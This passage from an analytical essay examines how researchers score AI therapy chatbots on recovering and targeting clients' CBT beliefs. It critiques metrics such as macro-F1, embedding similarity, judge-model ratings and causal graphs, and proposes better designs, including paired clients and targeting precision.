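The program's micro-F1 is higher than GPT-4's macro-F1 of 0.80, even though the program uses no conversation with the client. The two averages measure different things, so this doesn't show that the program beat GPT-4. But if a paper reported a micro-F1 of 0.84 on these clients, that score would not be evidence that the chatbot understood them.

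Macro-F1 is harder to exploit, but a program can still raise its score by naming every belief. For example, a program that adds "worthless" to every answer gets some credit for the 15 clients who hold that belief.

| Who answers | Macro-F1, three headings | Macro-F1, 19 beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after reading the conversation | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| The "expert" column | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| A program that always names every belief on the list | 0.66 | 0.34 |
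| A program that always answers "helpless and unlovable" | 0.58 | n/a |

One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the distance between the guesser and a perfect score the reader has covered:

(score − guesser's score) / (1 − guesser's score).

GPT-4 covered about two fifths of the distance on the three headings and about one fifth on the 19 beliefs. These figures are rough because the program's scores are based on all 106 clients, while GPT-4's are based on the 40 in the experts' sessions, where the mix of beliefs may differ.

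Macro-F1 also depends on how the scoring software handles rare beliefs that no client in the sample holds. Two of the 19 beliefs have no clients in the collection, and a sample of 40 conversations may well lack a few more. Some software counts an empty category as zero, and some leaves it out. Leaving out the two empty ones raises the program's macro-F1 from 0.34 to 0.38 without any change in its answers, so a published macro-F1 should include the rule for empty categories.

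CBT-Bench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses the same two levels of label. One task has 184 examples for the three headings, and another has 112 examples for the 19 finer beliefs. The tasks test only whether the model can name the beliefs in written examples, since it has no client to question.

Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Roleplaying with Structure*, tested small open models on both tasks. Llama-3-8B scored an F1 of 0.69 on the three headings and 0.43 on the 19 beliefs. They also trained copies of it on simulated therapy conversations. The best copy scored 0.74 on the headings, but five copies scored only 0.31 to 0.37 on the 19 beliefs, below the original model. The training evidently didn't teach them to tell similar beliefs apart. These models have about eight billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the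 strongest current models can do.

Vu and colleagues also show why recall should be reported with precision. MentaLLaMA, a model built to detect signs of mental illness in social media posts, had a recall of 0.73 on the 19 beliefs, higher than Llama-3-8B's 0.62, but its F1 was only 0.27. High recall with such a low F1 means that it named far too many beliefs, much like the program that names them all.

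### Choosing the right text out of five

Intermediate beliefs, coping strategies and automatic thoughts are free text, so they can't be scored by counting labels from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions. For each conversation and each component, GPT-4 received the true entry from the client's diagram and four entries drawn at random from other diagrams, and picked the one the conversation reflected most closely. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

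GPT-4 was right 97% of the time for situations, 93% for coping strategies, 92% for intermediate beliefs, 88% for automatic thoughts and 84% for behaviours. It is odd that GPT-4 did worse on behaviours than on intermediate beliefs, because clients can report their behaviour more easily.

The random alternatives probably explain this. Different people do similar things when upset, such as cancelling plans or crying, so the options for behaviour can resemble one another. But an intermediate belief often mentions the part of life it concerns. If a client has talked about debt, and only one of the five options mentions money, GPT-4 can pick it even without evidence that the client holds that belief.

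The category counts show how often a question is this easy. Eight of the 106 diagrams concern money. If the four alternatives come at random from the other 105, the probability that none of them concerns money is

(98 × 97 × 96 × 95) / (105 × 104 × 103 × 102) = 76%.

For a client with trouble at work, a more common subject, the figure is still 44%. Knowing the subject of the conversation may be enough to answer such questions.

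Harder wrong options would make the format more useful. An author could take all five options from clients in the same kind of situation and write at least one that a hasty listener would choose. For the man who missed his alarm, the true rule is that nothing he does will change his situation because he can't control himself. A good wrong option would be that if he can't manage something as simple as getting up, he isn't fit for his job. Both rules fit what happened that morning, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what he says about himself.

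Choosing the right belief from a list is easier than writing it unaided, which is what a chatbot would have to do with a real client. A chatbot may pick the right belief from five options but never come up with it without them.

### Similarity between texts

For MindVoyager's second score, the Induced Diagram Similarity Score, a language model extracts a core belief, an intermediate belief, a coping strategy and a history from the dialogue as free text after a session. The evaluator then compares each with the corresponding free-text entry in the key.

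Kim and colleagues' algorithm extracts the diagram from the dialogue, which contains both speakers' turns, although their formula describes the diagram as the one the chatbot inferred. The chatbot never submits a diagram. If it suggests to the client that he is out of control and he answers "Yeah, I guess so", the extractor can take the belief from the chatbot's own words. A chatbot that misunderstands a belief the client states can also score as well as one that understands it, because the client's words are still in the transcript.

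They compared the texts with an embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002. It turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how close the texts are:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|).

Each comparison must have been scored as a match or a miss, because the published scores all correspond to whole numbers of matches. With clients of normal difficulty, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 21.33%, 30.67%, 16.00% and 8.00% on the four elements, which are 16, 23, 12 and 6 out of 75. An average of cosines could take almost any value. Presumably a cosine above some threshold counted as a match, but Kim and colleagues do not give the threshold, and a different one could change every score.

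The number 75 is informative too. There were 98 sessions with normal clients, and GPT-4o-mini opened the internal part of the diagram in 75 of them. The same match holds for all six therapist models. The score therefore seems to cover only the sessions in which the gate opened, and a chatbot pays no penalty for the rest. To include them, multiply by the exposure rate for the internal part:

hits / all sessions = (hits / opened sessions) × (opened sessions / all sessions).

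| Therapist model | Sessions opened, of 98 | Core beliefs matched | Share of opened sessions | Share of all sessions | Mean of four elements, as published | The same, over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 97 | 33 | 34% | 34% | 21.9% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 30 | 31% | 31% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 23 | 31% | 23% | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 20 | 26% | 20% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
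| Camel | 72 | 19 | 26% | 19% | 18.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 12 | 22% | 12% | 20.0% | 11.2% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B tie on core beliefs in the published scores, but Llama is well ahead when all sessions are counted. Counting all sessions also moves GPT-4o from second place to last on the mean of the four elements. Its published score covers only the 55 clients who opened up to it, and they may have been the easier ones.

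The same arithmetic suggests a mistake in the published table. GPT-4o-mini's scores are 8, 9, 3 and 0 out of 33 in the column for easy clients, and its scores in the column for hard clients are out of 46. But it opened the diagram for 46 easy clients, which is most of them, and for 33 hard ones.

| Therapist model | Denominator in the "easy" column | Hard sessions opened | Denominator in the "hard" column | Easy sessions opened |
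|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 | 33 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 25 | 32 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 39 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48 | 48 | 49 | 49 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Camel | 29 | 29 | 38 | 38 |

Claude-3.5-Haiku's counts are equal, so they can't show whether the two columns were swapped, but the other five are all consistent with a swap. This is an inference from the figures that only the session records could confirm. The exposure rates are probably in the right columns, since they fall from easy to hard as expected.

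The denominators also suggest 49 sessions each with easy and hard clients, although the exposure rates alone would fit 98 as well. If there were 49, GPT-4o's 44.90% for opening everything with hard clients is 22 sessions, and small differences between models in those columns deserve even less weight.

A swap would change what the scores mean. Kim and colleagues found no relation between difficulty and similarity, and named Llama-3.1-70B and Claude-3.5-Haiku as the best models. With the columns swapped, the average over the six models is 18.2% for easy clients, 18.9% for normal ones and 16.4% for hard ones, so scores are slightly lowest for hard clients. Claude-3.5-Haiku's 22.4%, the highest score in the table, would be for easy clients. With hard clients, the model would score 15.1% and rank fifth of six, or second if unopened sessions count as misses.

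The low scores are partly a result of the design, which instructs the client model to convey its beliefs implicitly and avoid stating them outright. If the client says "once it starts, that's the day gone", the extractor has to infer a belief before anything can be compared. Coping strategies did worst, with no match above 12.5% for any model at any level, and history and core beliefs did best. The extractor and the unstated threshold could account for some of the misses, so clients may have elaborated more than the scores suggest.

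Embeddings also tend to give higher similarity scores to sentences that share words and subjects. If the belief in the answer key is "I am out of control", then "I have to stay in control" has similar wording, but it is a rule that someone lives by, and a person who always keeps it may never feel out of control. "Once I start, nothing stops me" shares almost no words with the key but means nearly the same thing. An evaluator who wants to use embeddings could collect pairs like these, have clinicians mark which ones match in meaning, and check whether any similarity threshold separates those from the rest.

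### Grades from a judge model

A language model can compare meanings more flexibly than cosine similarity can. Liu and colleagues used a three-point scale for the accuracy of each reconstructed entry, where 1 means not accurate, 2 slightly accurate and 3 very accurate.

CCD-CBT divides the therapist's work between two agents. The therapist agent writes the replies. The control agent reads the dialogue at every turn, updates its own version of the client's diagram and gives the therapist agent instructions for what to try next. Neither has access to the client's actual diagram. The session passes through identification, assessment, intervention and summary, and the control agent decides when to move to the next stage.

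Identification follows eight steps that each help fill in the diagram. The control agent recommends reaching the core belief through the downward arrow, a CBT technique in which the therapist takes an automatic thought and asks what it would mean if it were true. In one published session, the client's core belief is listed in the answer key as "worthless". She has a cold and a heavy workload, and fears that resting will make her look less capable. The therapist agent asks what it would mean for her if the work weren't finished on time.

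| Component | Not accurate | Slightly accurate | Very accurate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 1 | 108 | 341 | 2.76 |
| Core beliefs | 1 | 129 | 320 | 2.71 |
| Coping strategies | 1 | 129 | 320 | 2.71 |
| Situation | 1 | 135 | 314 | 2.70 |
| Emotions | 3 | 152 | 295 | 2.65 |
| Intermediate beliefs | 0 | 167 | 283 | 2.63 |
| Relevant history | 2 | 169 | 279 | 2.62 |
| Automatic thoughts | 1 | 233 | 216 | 2.48 |

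The scale starts at 1, so an average of 2.71 out of 3 is not equivalent to 90%. The share rated very accurate is 71% for core beliefs and 48% for automatic thoughts. The rows for core beliefs and coping strategies have the same three counts. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, which would make one of the rows wrong.

The middle grade, "slightly accurate", is hard to interpret for core beliefs. Each key has one of only three core beliefs, so a reconstruction that uses the same list should be either right or wrong. Yet the judge rated 129 reconstructions slightly accurate and only one inaccurate. It may have given the middle grade to some wrong labels, such as "unlovable" where the key had "worthless". Liu and colleagues don't name the judge for this comparison, but they used GPT-4o-mini for their main automatic ratings.

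It is also surprising that automatic thoughts have the lowest average, because clients usually talk about them first and a therapist would normally work back from them to the core belief. The control agent apparently got the belief right more often than the thought it should have inferred it from. Part of the reason must be that a free sentence is harder to match than one of three words. The result also fits the worry that GPT-4o can guess a belief that GPT-4o wrote, even from a rough idea of the situation.

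A client's history is harder to guess, so its score is better evidence that the chatbot listened. The judge rated 62% of the histories very accurate, so clients must have disclosed a good deal. But some histories are easy to guess. For example, the worker with the cold has a history of intense stress over deadlines, which anyone might assume after hearing that she is ill and worried about her deadlines.

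An evaluator can measure how leniently a judge scores by having it compare each reconstruction with a different client's diagram. The study of psychodynamic formulations used mismatched pairs like these to set a floor for the human raters' scores. If a judge gave mismatched core beliefs an average of 2.0, the score of 2.71 would be 71% of the way from that floor to the top of the scale. With an average of 1.5, that score would be 81% of the way.

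### Two scores that measure different things

CCD-CBT's 71% and MindVoyager's 31% both describe how often a system recovered a client's core belief, but the two tests differ in nearly every respect that affects the number. The gap therefore doesn't show that CCD-CBT understands clients more than twice as well.

| | MindVoyager | CCD-CBT |
|---|---|---|
| What the client model knows | No beliefs until the gate opens | The whole diagram from the start |
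| Who writes the formulation | A model that reads the finished dialogue | A control agent that also steers the questions |
| Core beliefs in the key | Psychologists' choices from 19 beliefs, often several per client | GPT-4o's choice from three |
| How the texts match | Hit or miss, threshold not stated | Three grades from a judge model |
| Sessions counted | Those in which the gate opened | All 450 |

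Most of these differences favour CCD-CBT, and only the last favours MindVoyager. Session length probably explains little, because CCD-CBT's dialogues average 16 turns and MindVoyager's last at most 15.

A fairly small experiment could test why the scores differ. It would run CCD-CBT's control agent on MindVoyager's transcripts, have it write a diagram for each client, and apply both scoring rules to the diagrams. If the agent still did well on masked clients with psychologists' keys, its original high score would reflect skill. If its score fell to around 30%, the easier test would better explain the original result.

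### Links between the right factors

A chatbot can fill in every box correctly and still misunderstand which of the client's troubles caused which. The man called in sick and got drunk, and his drinking led to a quarrel with his girlfriend. A chatbot might conclude instead that the quarrel drove him to drink. It would then plan couples' communication exercises, even though his problem is with mornings.

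*InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) compared whole graphs based on transcripts of 46 intake sessions. Each point in a graph is a factor, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Two clinicians drew a graph for each session using the 5Ps categories, but left out protective factors because these seldom come up in intake sessions. Llama-3 8B listed the factors and then decided, one pair at a time, whether the first caused the second. These sessions have no hidden key, so a clinician's graph serves as the standard.

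| Average over 46 sessions | Clinician A and clinician B | Llama-3 and A | Llama-3 and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the graph (NetSimile) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Wording of the factors | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Wording of the linked pairs | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model's graphs fall within the range of human variation. This holds only for the first half of the sessions, where the two clinicians' graphs were less similar in shape to each other (0.37) than to the model's (0.40 and 0.46). A different pair of clinicians annotated the second half, and their graphs were more similar to each other (0.53) than to the model's (0.36 and 0.40).

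None of the three measures fully captures whether the causes are right. NetSimile compares features such as the number of arrows at each point and ignores the words, so two clients with entirely different problems would match perfectly if their graphs had the same shape. The wording scores use embeddings, so they need a mismatched baseline, as a judge model does. Without knowing what two unrelated clients would score, nobody can tell whether 0.70 is high. The score for linked pairs also averages the best match for each arrow, so it gives credit for near misses and may barely drop when an arrow points the wrong way.

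With a hidden key, counting arrows would be simpler:

link F1 = 2 × arrows in both graphs / (arrows named + arrows in the key).

Reversing the arrow between the drinking and the quarrel would then count as a mistake, because arrows that point in opposite directions are different arrows.

Such a count needs a rule for shortcuts. Where clinicians drew a chain from A to B to C, Llama-3 often added an arrow directly from A to C. Its graphs contained 1.06 triangles on average, against 0.40 and 0.14 for the clinicians. If the model reproduces a clinician's chain but adds the shortcut, two of its three arrows match the clinician's two, for a link F1 of 0.8. Experts generally found the extra arrows plausible, and A does affect C through B. An evaluator could add the implied shortcuts to both graphs before counting, raising the score to 1. The clinicians' simpler graphs are more useful in practice,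 though, because they show the therapist where to intervene.

A standard CBT diagram gives little basis for scoring the links in a chatbot's formulation. Its arrows run from core belief to rule to thought to behaviour for every client, so a chatbot can get them right by knowing the standard diagram. Scoring the links would require an answer key that specifies which events set off which reactions in this particular client.

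### What the intake form gives away

The baseline for guessing is a diagram that the therapist model fills in before it talks to the client. For this baseline, the model should get exactly the intake information it would have had in the session. In MindVoyager that is a short form, but in PATIENT-Ψ-TRAINER it includes the relevant history.

The average improvement can hide two opposite effects. Suppose a chatbot names the right core belief for 55 of 100 clients from the intake form and for 70 after talking to them.

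| | Right after the conversation | Wrong after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the form | 45 | 10 |
| Wrong from the form | 25 | 20 |

After the conversation, the chatbot had corrected 25 answers and changed 10 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 15. The 10 new errors are worth reading individually, because the client may have invented a detail, such as a contemptuous father, or the chatbot may have asked a leading question and accepted the answer. A chatbot that corrected 15 answers and introduced no errors would have the same net gain but would be safer.

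Language models can give different answers to the same form from one run to the next, so a single baseline run would count some lucky guesses as knowledge. Averaging several runs per client gives a steadier baseline.

This baseline also shows which boxes are worth testing. If the situation can be named from the form alone 95% of the time, a high score for situations isn't evidence of the chatbot's skill, and a mean over all eight boxes will overstate that skill.

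### Clients who differ in one belief

The baseline measures how much a chatbot can guess. Paired clients, which an author can also use to check a key, keep the chatbot from scoring well by guessing. Suppose a second client has the same intake form as the man who missed his alarm but a different core belief, that he is a failure. The chatbot talks to each client in a separate session and gets credit only if it names the right belief for both.

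A chatbot that relies on the intake form has the same information about both men. If it always gives the same answer, it is right about one of them at most, and it never gets a pair. If it guesses at random, let q be the probability that it says "out of control" and r the probability that it says "a failure". Then

P(both right) = q × r ≤ 1/4,

because q and r add up to 1 at most. A chatbot that listens well enough to be right 70% of the time about each man gets about 49% of pairs if its errors are independent.

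A chatbot could always include the right belief by naming both every time. It should therefore pass only if it names the client's own belief and leaves out his twin's. This is fair only if the client doesn't hold the twin's belief too, so the author has to make sure that the first man doesn't also see himself as a failure.

Pairs also remove the need for a threshold when the beliefs are free text. The evaluator compares the chatbot's formulation with both keys and asks which is closer:

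success if similarity(formulation, own key) > similarity(formulation, twin's key).

A lenient judge, or an embedding model that rates everything as similar, does less harm here because it raises the scores against both keys. Comparing the two scores still indicates whether the formulation fits this man better than the other one.

The chatbot's mistakes are also informative. If it says both men believe they are failures, it probably relied on its expectations over what they said. If it mostly names a third belief, it may have misunderstood the whole situation, or the client may have said too little. Human readers of the transcripts can help tell these cases apart, though they may also fail on some pairs, as they did on some of PATIENTACT's written profiles.

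Clinicians who provide the comparison score should interview only one man from each pair, since anyone who met both would notice the trick. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* used a suitable arrangement in which each expert interviewed one version of every case and a colleague interviewed the other. A therapist model that keeps no memory between sessions can interview both men.

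## Scoring whether the chatbot works on the right beliefs

A chatbot may correctly name the man's core belief and still not work on it. Filling in a diagram and choosing the next reply are separate tasks for a language model, so it can fill in the diagram well and then choose its reply without using it.

A system's own instructions can also direct it away from the core belief. CCD-CBT's control agent works down to the core belief while reconstructing the diagram, but its instructions for the intervention stage concern automatic thoughts. Liu and colleagues have it suggest alternatives to the automatic thought, check how strongly the client believes them, and set a behavioural experiment (a real-life test of a belief) if the client believes them less than 90%. The therapist agent still has the core belief in its copy of the diagram, but no step in this stage addresses that belief.

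### Taking the diagram away

Researchers can test whether a formulation guides the therapy by removing it. Liu and colleagues compared CCD-CBT with a version trained on the same dialogues but run without the diagram. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *DMT-CBT*, using a system that conducts six sessions and keeps a record of the client's beliefs, emotions and progress. In both studies, language models acted as judges, using six items from the CTRS.

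| Skill | CCD-CBT without diagram | CCD-CBT with diagram | DMT-CBT without record | DMT-CBT with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.71 | 4.90 | 4.79 | 4.94 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4.51 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.71 |
| Collaboration | 4.71 | 4.87 | 4.83 | 5.08 |
| Guided discovery | 4.63 | 4.74 | 4.57 | 4.78 |
| Focus on key cognitions | 4.47 | 4.57 | 4.41 | 4.65 |
| Strategy | 4.23 | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.38 |

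CCD-CBT's gain of 0.13 for strategy equals one extra point in about one session out of eight, and the paper reports no significance test for it. Removing the diagram lowered the three general skills by 0.16 to 0.19 and the three CBT skills by only 0.10 to 0.13, although the paper says the CBT skills were hurt most. The score for focus fell least, but it should have fallen a good deal if the diagram mainly helped the chatbot choose the right belief to work on.

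The DMT-CBT result is closer to what we would expect from a useful formulation. Without the record, CBT skills fell by 0.22 on average and general skills by 0.14. The declines in focus and strategy were statistically significant, but the decline in guided discovery was not.

Both comparisons removed more than a formulation, so some or all of the gains could come from the other parts. The full CCD-CBT system gives the therapist agent a technique to use at every turn, whereas the reduced version has only a general instruction to use professional CBT skills. DMT-CBT's record includes the progress of treatment as well as beliefs.

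The CCD-CBT judge, GPT-4o-mini, also rated the sessions without seeing the client's diagram, and a different judge might have given different results. GPT-4o-mini scored SoulChat2.0, another counselling model, above Camel on all three CBT skills. Gemini-3-Flash, which Liu and colleagues used as a cross-check, scored Camel higher on all three, by 0.21 to 0.42. They didn't use Gemini to repeat the comparison with and without the diagram.

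A better experiment would change what the diagram says and keep everything else the same. The therapist model would get the man's own diagram in one session and his twin's in another, while the client stayed the same. If the diagram guides the work, then

P(works on control | diagram says "out of control") − P(works on control | diagram says "a failure")

should be well above zero. If the difference is close to zero, better formulations won't improve the therapy until the model learns to use them. Showing the model a diagram breaks the secrecy of the key, so these sessions couldn't also count towards its scores for drawing out or naming beliefs.

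### Knowing CBT and falling back on validation

In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 220 multiple-choice questions based on CBT licensing exams. The models answered 75% to 96% of them correctly. DeepSeek-R1-8B had the best exam score, but experts gave its replies to clients the lowest rating for effectiveness, 3.53 out of 5.

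For the main study, the researchers built 14 clients from role-played CBT sessions, and GPT-4o-mini played each for ten turns. GPT-4o-mini also sorted what the client said into triggers, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviours. Three therapist models received this outline along with related clinical terms. At each turn, the therapist model drafted three replies, one validating the client's feelings, one using Socratic questioning (questions that help a client examine a thought) and one offering an alternative perspective. It then selected one as the most helpful.

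| Therapist model | Validation and reflection | Socratic questioning | Alternative perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 30 | 109 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 115 | 25 | 0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that all the models remained biased towards validation. This is true of Mistral and GPT-OSS, but Gemma chose Socratic questioning in 109 of its 140 turns. Together, the three models offered another perspective in only 15 of 420 turns.

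They also conclude that the guidance hardly changed the models' behaviour, based on a measure they call Protocol Leverage Force:

F = w × Δ² / (d + ε).

Here w is the weight of the chosen strategy, and Δ is how much closer the guided reply is to the client's words than the model's default reply is, measured with embeddings. d is the distance between the guided reply and the average default reply, and ε allows for the model's sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. The three models averaged between 1.18% and 1.34%.

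Those percentages are based on the square of how far the reply moved, so 1% doesn't mean that 1% of the behaviour changed. If w is 1, d + ε is 0.5 and the reply moves by 0.1 (about the typical shift when Mistral asked Socratic questions), F is only 2%, because squaring 0.1 gives 0.01. Squaring also hides whether the reply moved towards the client's words or away from them. The guidance probably did some good, because in an earlier stage of the research, the share of replies that GPT-5.1 judged appropriate was 5 to 7 percentage points higher when the models had it.

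Sinha and colleagues found more direct evidence, at the same early stage, that a model can have a formulation and not use it. They traced the concepts in each model's reasoning back to the materials it had received. When DeepSeek-R1-8B reasoned about an alternative perspective, 11.1% of its concepts came from the outline of the client's thoughts, and the other 88.9% had no source in those materials. For Gemma, only 2.4% had no source.

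Counting strategies doesn't show whether a chatbot works on the right belief, because a Socratic question can examine any belief. One client in the study said he made no errors at work and so couldn't be wrong about his coworkers. Gemma asked whether he had ever received feedback that suggested room for improvement. The question tests his claim about errors, but the study has no record of his core belief, so nobody can check whether the question brought the conversation closer to it.

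A validating reply isn't necessarily a missed opportunity either. Experts interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) disagreed about chatbots that affirm the client's views. One thought the situation called for validation, another thought constant agreement fails to challenge the client's thinking, and a third thought the challenge should come later. The eight reviewers in the study by Sinha and colleagues also agreed little on which of the three replies was best (Fleiss' κ between 0.02 and 0.12). Reviewers agreed more when they only had to say which strategy a reply used (α = 0.44). Coders should therefore score more reliably when they describe what the chatbot did than when they judge what it should have done.

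### A targeting score

To measure targeting, a coder, who may be a clinician or a language model, goes through the transcript with the answer key.

1. The coder marks every therapist turn that questions or tests a belief. Asking for evidence, suggesting another explanation and setting a behavioural experiment all count. Sympathy, fact-finding and practical advice do not. For short, each marked turn is a challenge, however gentle it is.
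2. For each challenge, the coder writes down the belief in question as a sentence the client might say.
3. The coder matches the sentence to a belief in the key, or marks it as outside the key.
4. If there is a match, the coder notes whether the belief is an automatic thought, a rule (intermediate belief) or a core belief.

Two ratios follow from this:

precision = challenges aimed at a belief in the key / all challenges
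coverage = beliefs in the key challenged at least once / all beliefs in the key.

The coder also reports how many of the matched challenges fall at each level.

The following session with the man who missed his alarm is invented. His key lists one automatic thought ("My whole day is written off now"), one rule (nothing he does will change his situation) and one core belief ("I am out of control").

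| Turn | What the chatbot does | Belief it challenges | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what went through his mind when he saw the time | None | n/a |
| 2 | Asks what makes him sure that the whole day was lost | "My whole day is written off" | Automatic thought |
| 3 | Asks whether he has ever started late and still got something done | "My whole day is written off" | Automatic thought |
| 4 | Suggests that his boss probably doesn't think he is lazy | "My boss thinks I'm lazy" | Outside the key |
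| 5 | Says that anyone would be angry with themselves after a morning like that | None | n/a |
| 6 | Proposes that next time he goes in late and notes what he has done by evening | "My whole day is written off" | Automatic thought |

Four of the six turns are challenges, and three of those match the key, so precision is 3/4. Coverage is 1/3 because the chatbot challenged one of the client's three beliefs. All three matched challenges target the automatic thought, and none addresses "I am out of control".

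Suppose that after turn 2 the man replied, "Once it starts, that's the day gone." The chatbot could have asked what he meant by "it", or what happens when he tries to stop it. Instead it kept collecting evidence about the day.

Turn 6 is the hardest to code. If the man goes to work late and has a reasonable afternoon, he will also have some evidence that he can recover after a slip, which counts against his core belief. The coder should go by the question the chatbot attaches to the experiment. Here the chatbot asks what he has done by evening, which tests the automatic thought. If it had asked him to notice whether he could stop a bad start from getting worse, the same experiment would have tested the core belief.

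The key also needs some preparation. The example leaves out the second half of the man's rule because it nearly repeats his core belief, and including it could let a single challenge match two levels.

A chatbot can have high precision even if it rarely challenges a belief. One that asks a single question about the lost day and then gives advice about sleep for five turns has a precision of 100%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of challenges alongside precision. They should also pool challenges from many sessions before calculating it, because with only four challenges, a different result on one of them changes precision by 25 percentage points.

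Precision is also a poor measure of the formulation when the challenges concern automatic thoughts, because clients usually say these out loud. A chatbot could dispute the client's last negative statement without knowing the belief behind it and still match the key most of the time. Evaluators could run such a chatbot as a baseline. It would rarely challenge a core belief that the client only hints at, so challenges to core beliefs are better evidence that a chatbot is using a formulation.

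The score so far can't tell a chatbot that misunderstood the client from one that understood him and ignored the result. If a chatbot writes "I am a failure" in its diagram and works on failure throughout, its therapy follows its formulation, and the fault lies in the naming. If it writes "I am out of control" and works on failure, the fault lies in the use. Both have zero precision against the key. Comparing the challenges with the chatbot's own diagram separates them:

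follow-through = challenges aimed at a belief in the chatbot's diagram / all challenges.

A chatbot that fills in its diagram at the end of the session might just describe what it had worked on. The evaluator should therefore ask for the diagram partway through, in a copy of the session, and count only the challenges that come after that point.

### When core beliefs are due

The chatbot in the example never reached the core belief, but that may have been good therapy if this was an early session, because CBT usually begins with automatic thoughts.

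The plan behind DMT-CBT sets out the order of a whole course of treatment. Liu and colleagues derived it from CBT manuals and books, including Judith Beck's *Cognitive Behavior Therapy: Basics and Beyond* (2020). The therapist covers the client's background and goals in the first session, defines the problems and draws out automatic thoughts in the second, and tests these thoughts in the third. The therapist then works on intermediate beliefs in the fourth session and core beliefs in the fifth, and prepares the client for setbacks in the sixth.

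*DiaCBT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) follows the same order in 108 synthetic cases of five sessions each, and cites the same book by Beck. A language model wrote the dialogues, using segments from transcripts of CBT sessions as examples. Of the 2,613 segments in the collection, 438 involve work on automatic thoughts and 192 involve work on intermediate or core beliefs. Work on automatic thoughts is more common early on, and work on the deeper beliefs becomes more common later. Because the sessions are simulated, they are better evidence of how developers have interpreted Beck's method than of how therapists divide their time.

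A score that rewards depth alone would therefore get the order wrong. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for challenging an automatic thought, two for a rule and three for a core belief. The invented session earns 3 points. A chatbot that spends three turns of a first meeting arguing that the man isn't out of control earns 9, although he may never have said he was.

Scoring against a session plan avoids this:

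plan score = challenges aimed at a key belief at the planned level / all challenges.

The invented session's six turns get a plan score of 3/4 as a third session in the DMT-CBT plan, but 0/4 as a fifth. The lower score is right because by the fifth session the man should have moved on from arguing about one bad day.

The evaluator has to decide which session the conversation represents, and existing tests can be unclear about this. The prompt for the CCD-CBT client, adapted from PATIENT-Ψ's, says that the client has been in therapy for several weeks, so work on core beliefs could well be due. But the therapist agent starts with no information from those weeks and has to build the diagram from scratch, as if this were a first meeting. A test designer could fix this by giving the chatbot notes from the earlier sessions, as long as they don't contain the core belief.

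Following a plan and choosing the right intervention are also separate skills. DMT-CBT recognised the stage of therapy correctly 92.9% of the time, but when choosing from three types of intervention, it matched the reference only 61.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues took the reference answers from their own simulated sessions, so some mismatches may have been reasonable alternatives.

A fixed plan can be too rigid as well. If the man says in his second session that he has never been able to control himself, a therapist shouldn't change the subject just because core beliefs are planned for the fifth. The plan score could make an exception for any belief that the client has already voiced in his own words. The plan can also be too fast for some clients. For example, a chatbot might score zero because it is rightly helping a severely depressed client get out of bed instead of working on the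 planned beliefs.

The order of treatment doesn't affect the naming score in the same way. A therapist can suspect in the first session that control is the issue but wait several weeks before working on it. A chatbot that names the core belief early and tests an automatic thought first may be doing both well, so evaluators shouldn't average the two scores.

### Telling a client what he believes

Suppose that in the fifth session the chatbot says, "You believe you're out of control, but you got through rehab, so that can't be true." The coder would give this full marks because it challenges the core belief at the planned level. The chatbot could instead ask the man how he got through the hardest weeks of rehab, and then how this fits with the idea that he can't stop himself. These questions would leave him to draw the conclusion himself, but they would get the same mark.

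Liu and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they wrote the therapist agent's prompt. It forbids the agent to point out the client's errors of thinking and tells it to encourage clients to explore and correct their thoughts independently. The targeting score needs one more label to tell whether a chatbot does this. For each matched challenge, the coder can record who first stated the conclusion:

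discovery rate = matched challenges where the client stated the conclusion first / matched challenges.

The score should not simply reward questions, because a chatbot can keep asking a client to elaborate without helping him test a belief. Zhou and colleagues counted in-depth questions, which encourage clients to say more about their thoughts, feelings or experiences. Camel asked 6.68 of these in an average conversation of 9.42 turns, and the model trained on DiaCBT asked 7.41 in 12.05 turns. Camel therefore asked more of them per turn (0.71 compared with 0.61), yet an LLM judge scored it lower for guided discovery (4.02 compared with 5.03).

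CBT also allows tentative suggestions, so it is best to judge the discovery rate across many sessions, where it will be clear whether a chatbot always supplies the conclusion.

### Beliefs that change too easily

An evaluator could more simply check whether the therapy worked. CBT therapists often ask clients to rate how strongly they believe a thought, for example from 0 to 100, before and after working on it. The evaluator could ask the simulated client for the same ratings of each belief in the key. If the right belief weakened, the chatbot presumably worked on it.

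There appears to be no published study that tests whether a simulated client's belief ratings fall only when the therapist addresses the relevant belief. Researchers usually measure something broader:

- *Steering the Compass* (2026) and CCD-CBT use the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a list of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.
- *PsychEval* (2026) uses the BDI-II, a depression questionnaire that covers hopelessness and self-criticism.
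- *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) tracks how close the client is to being ready to change a habit.

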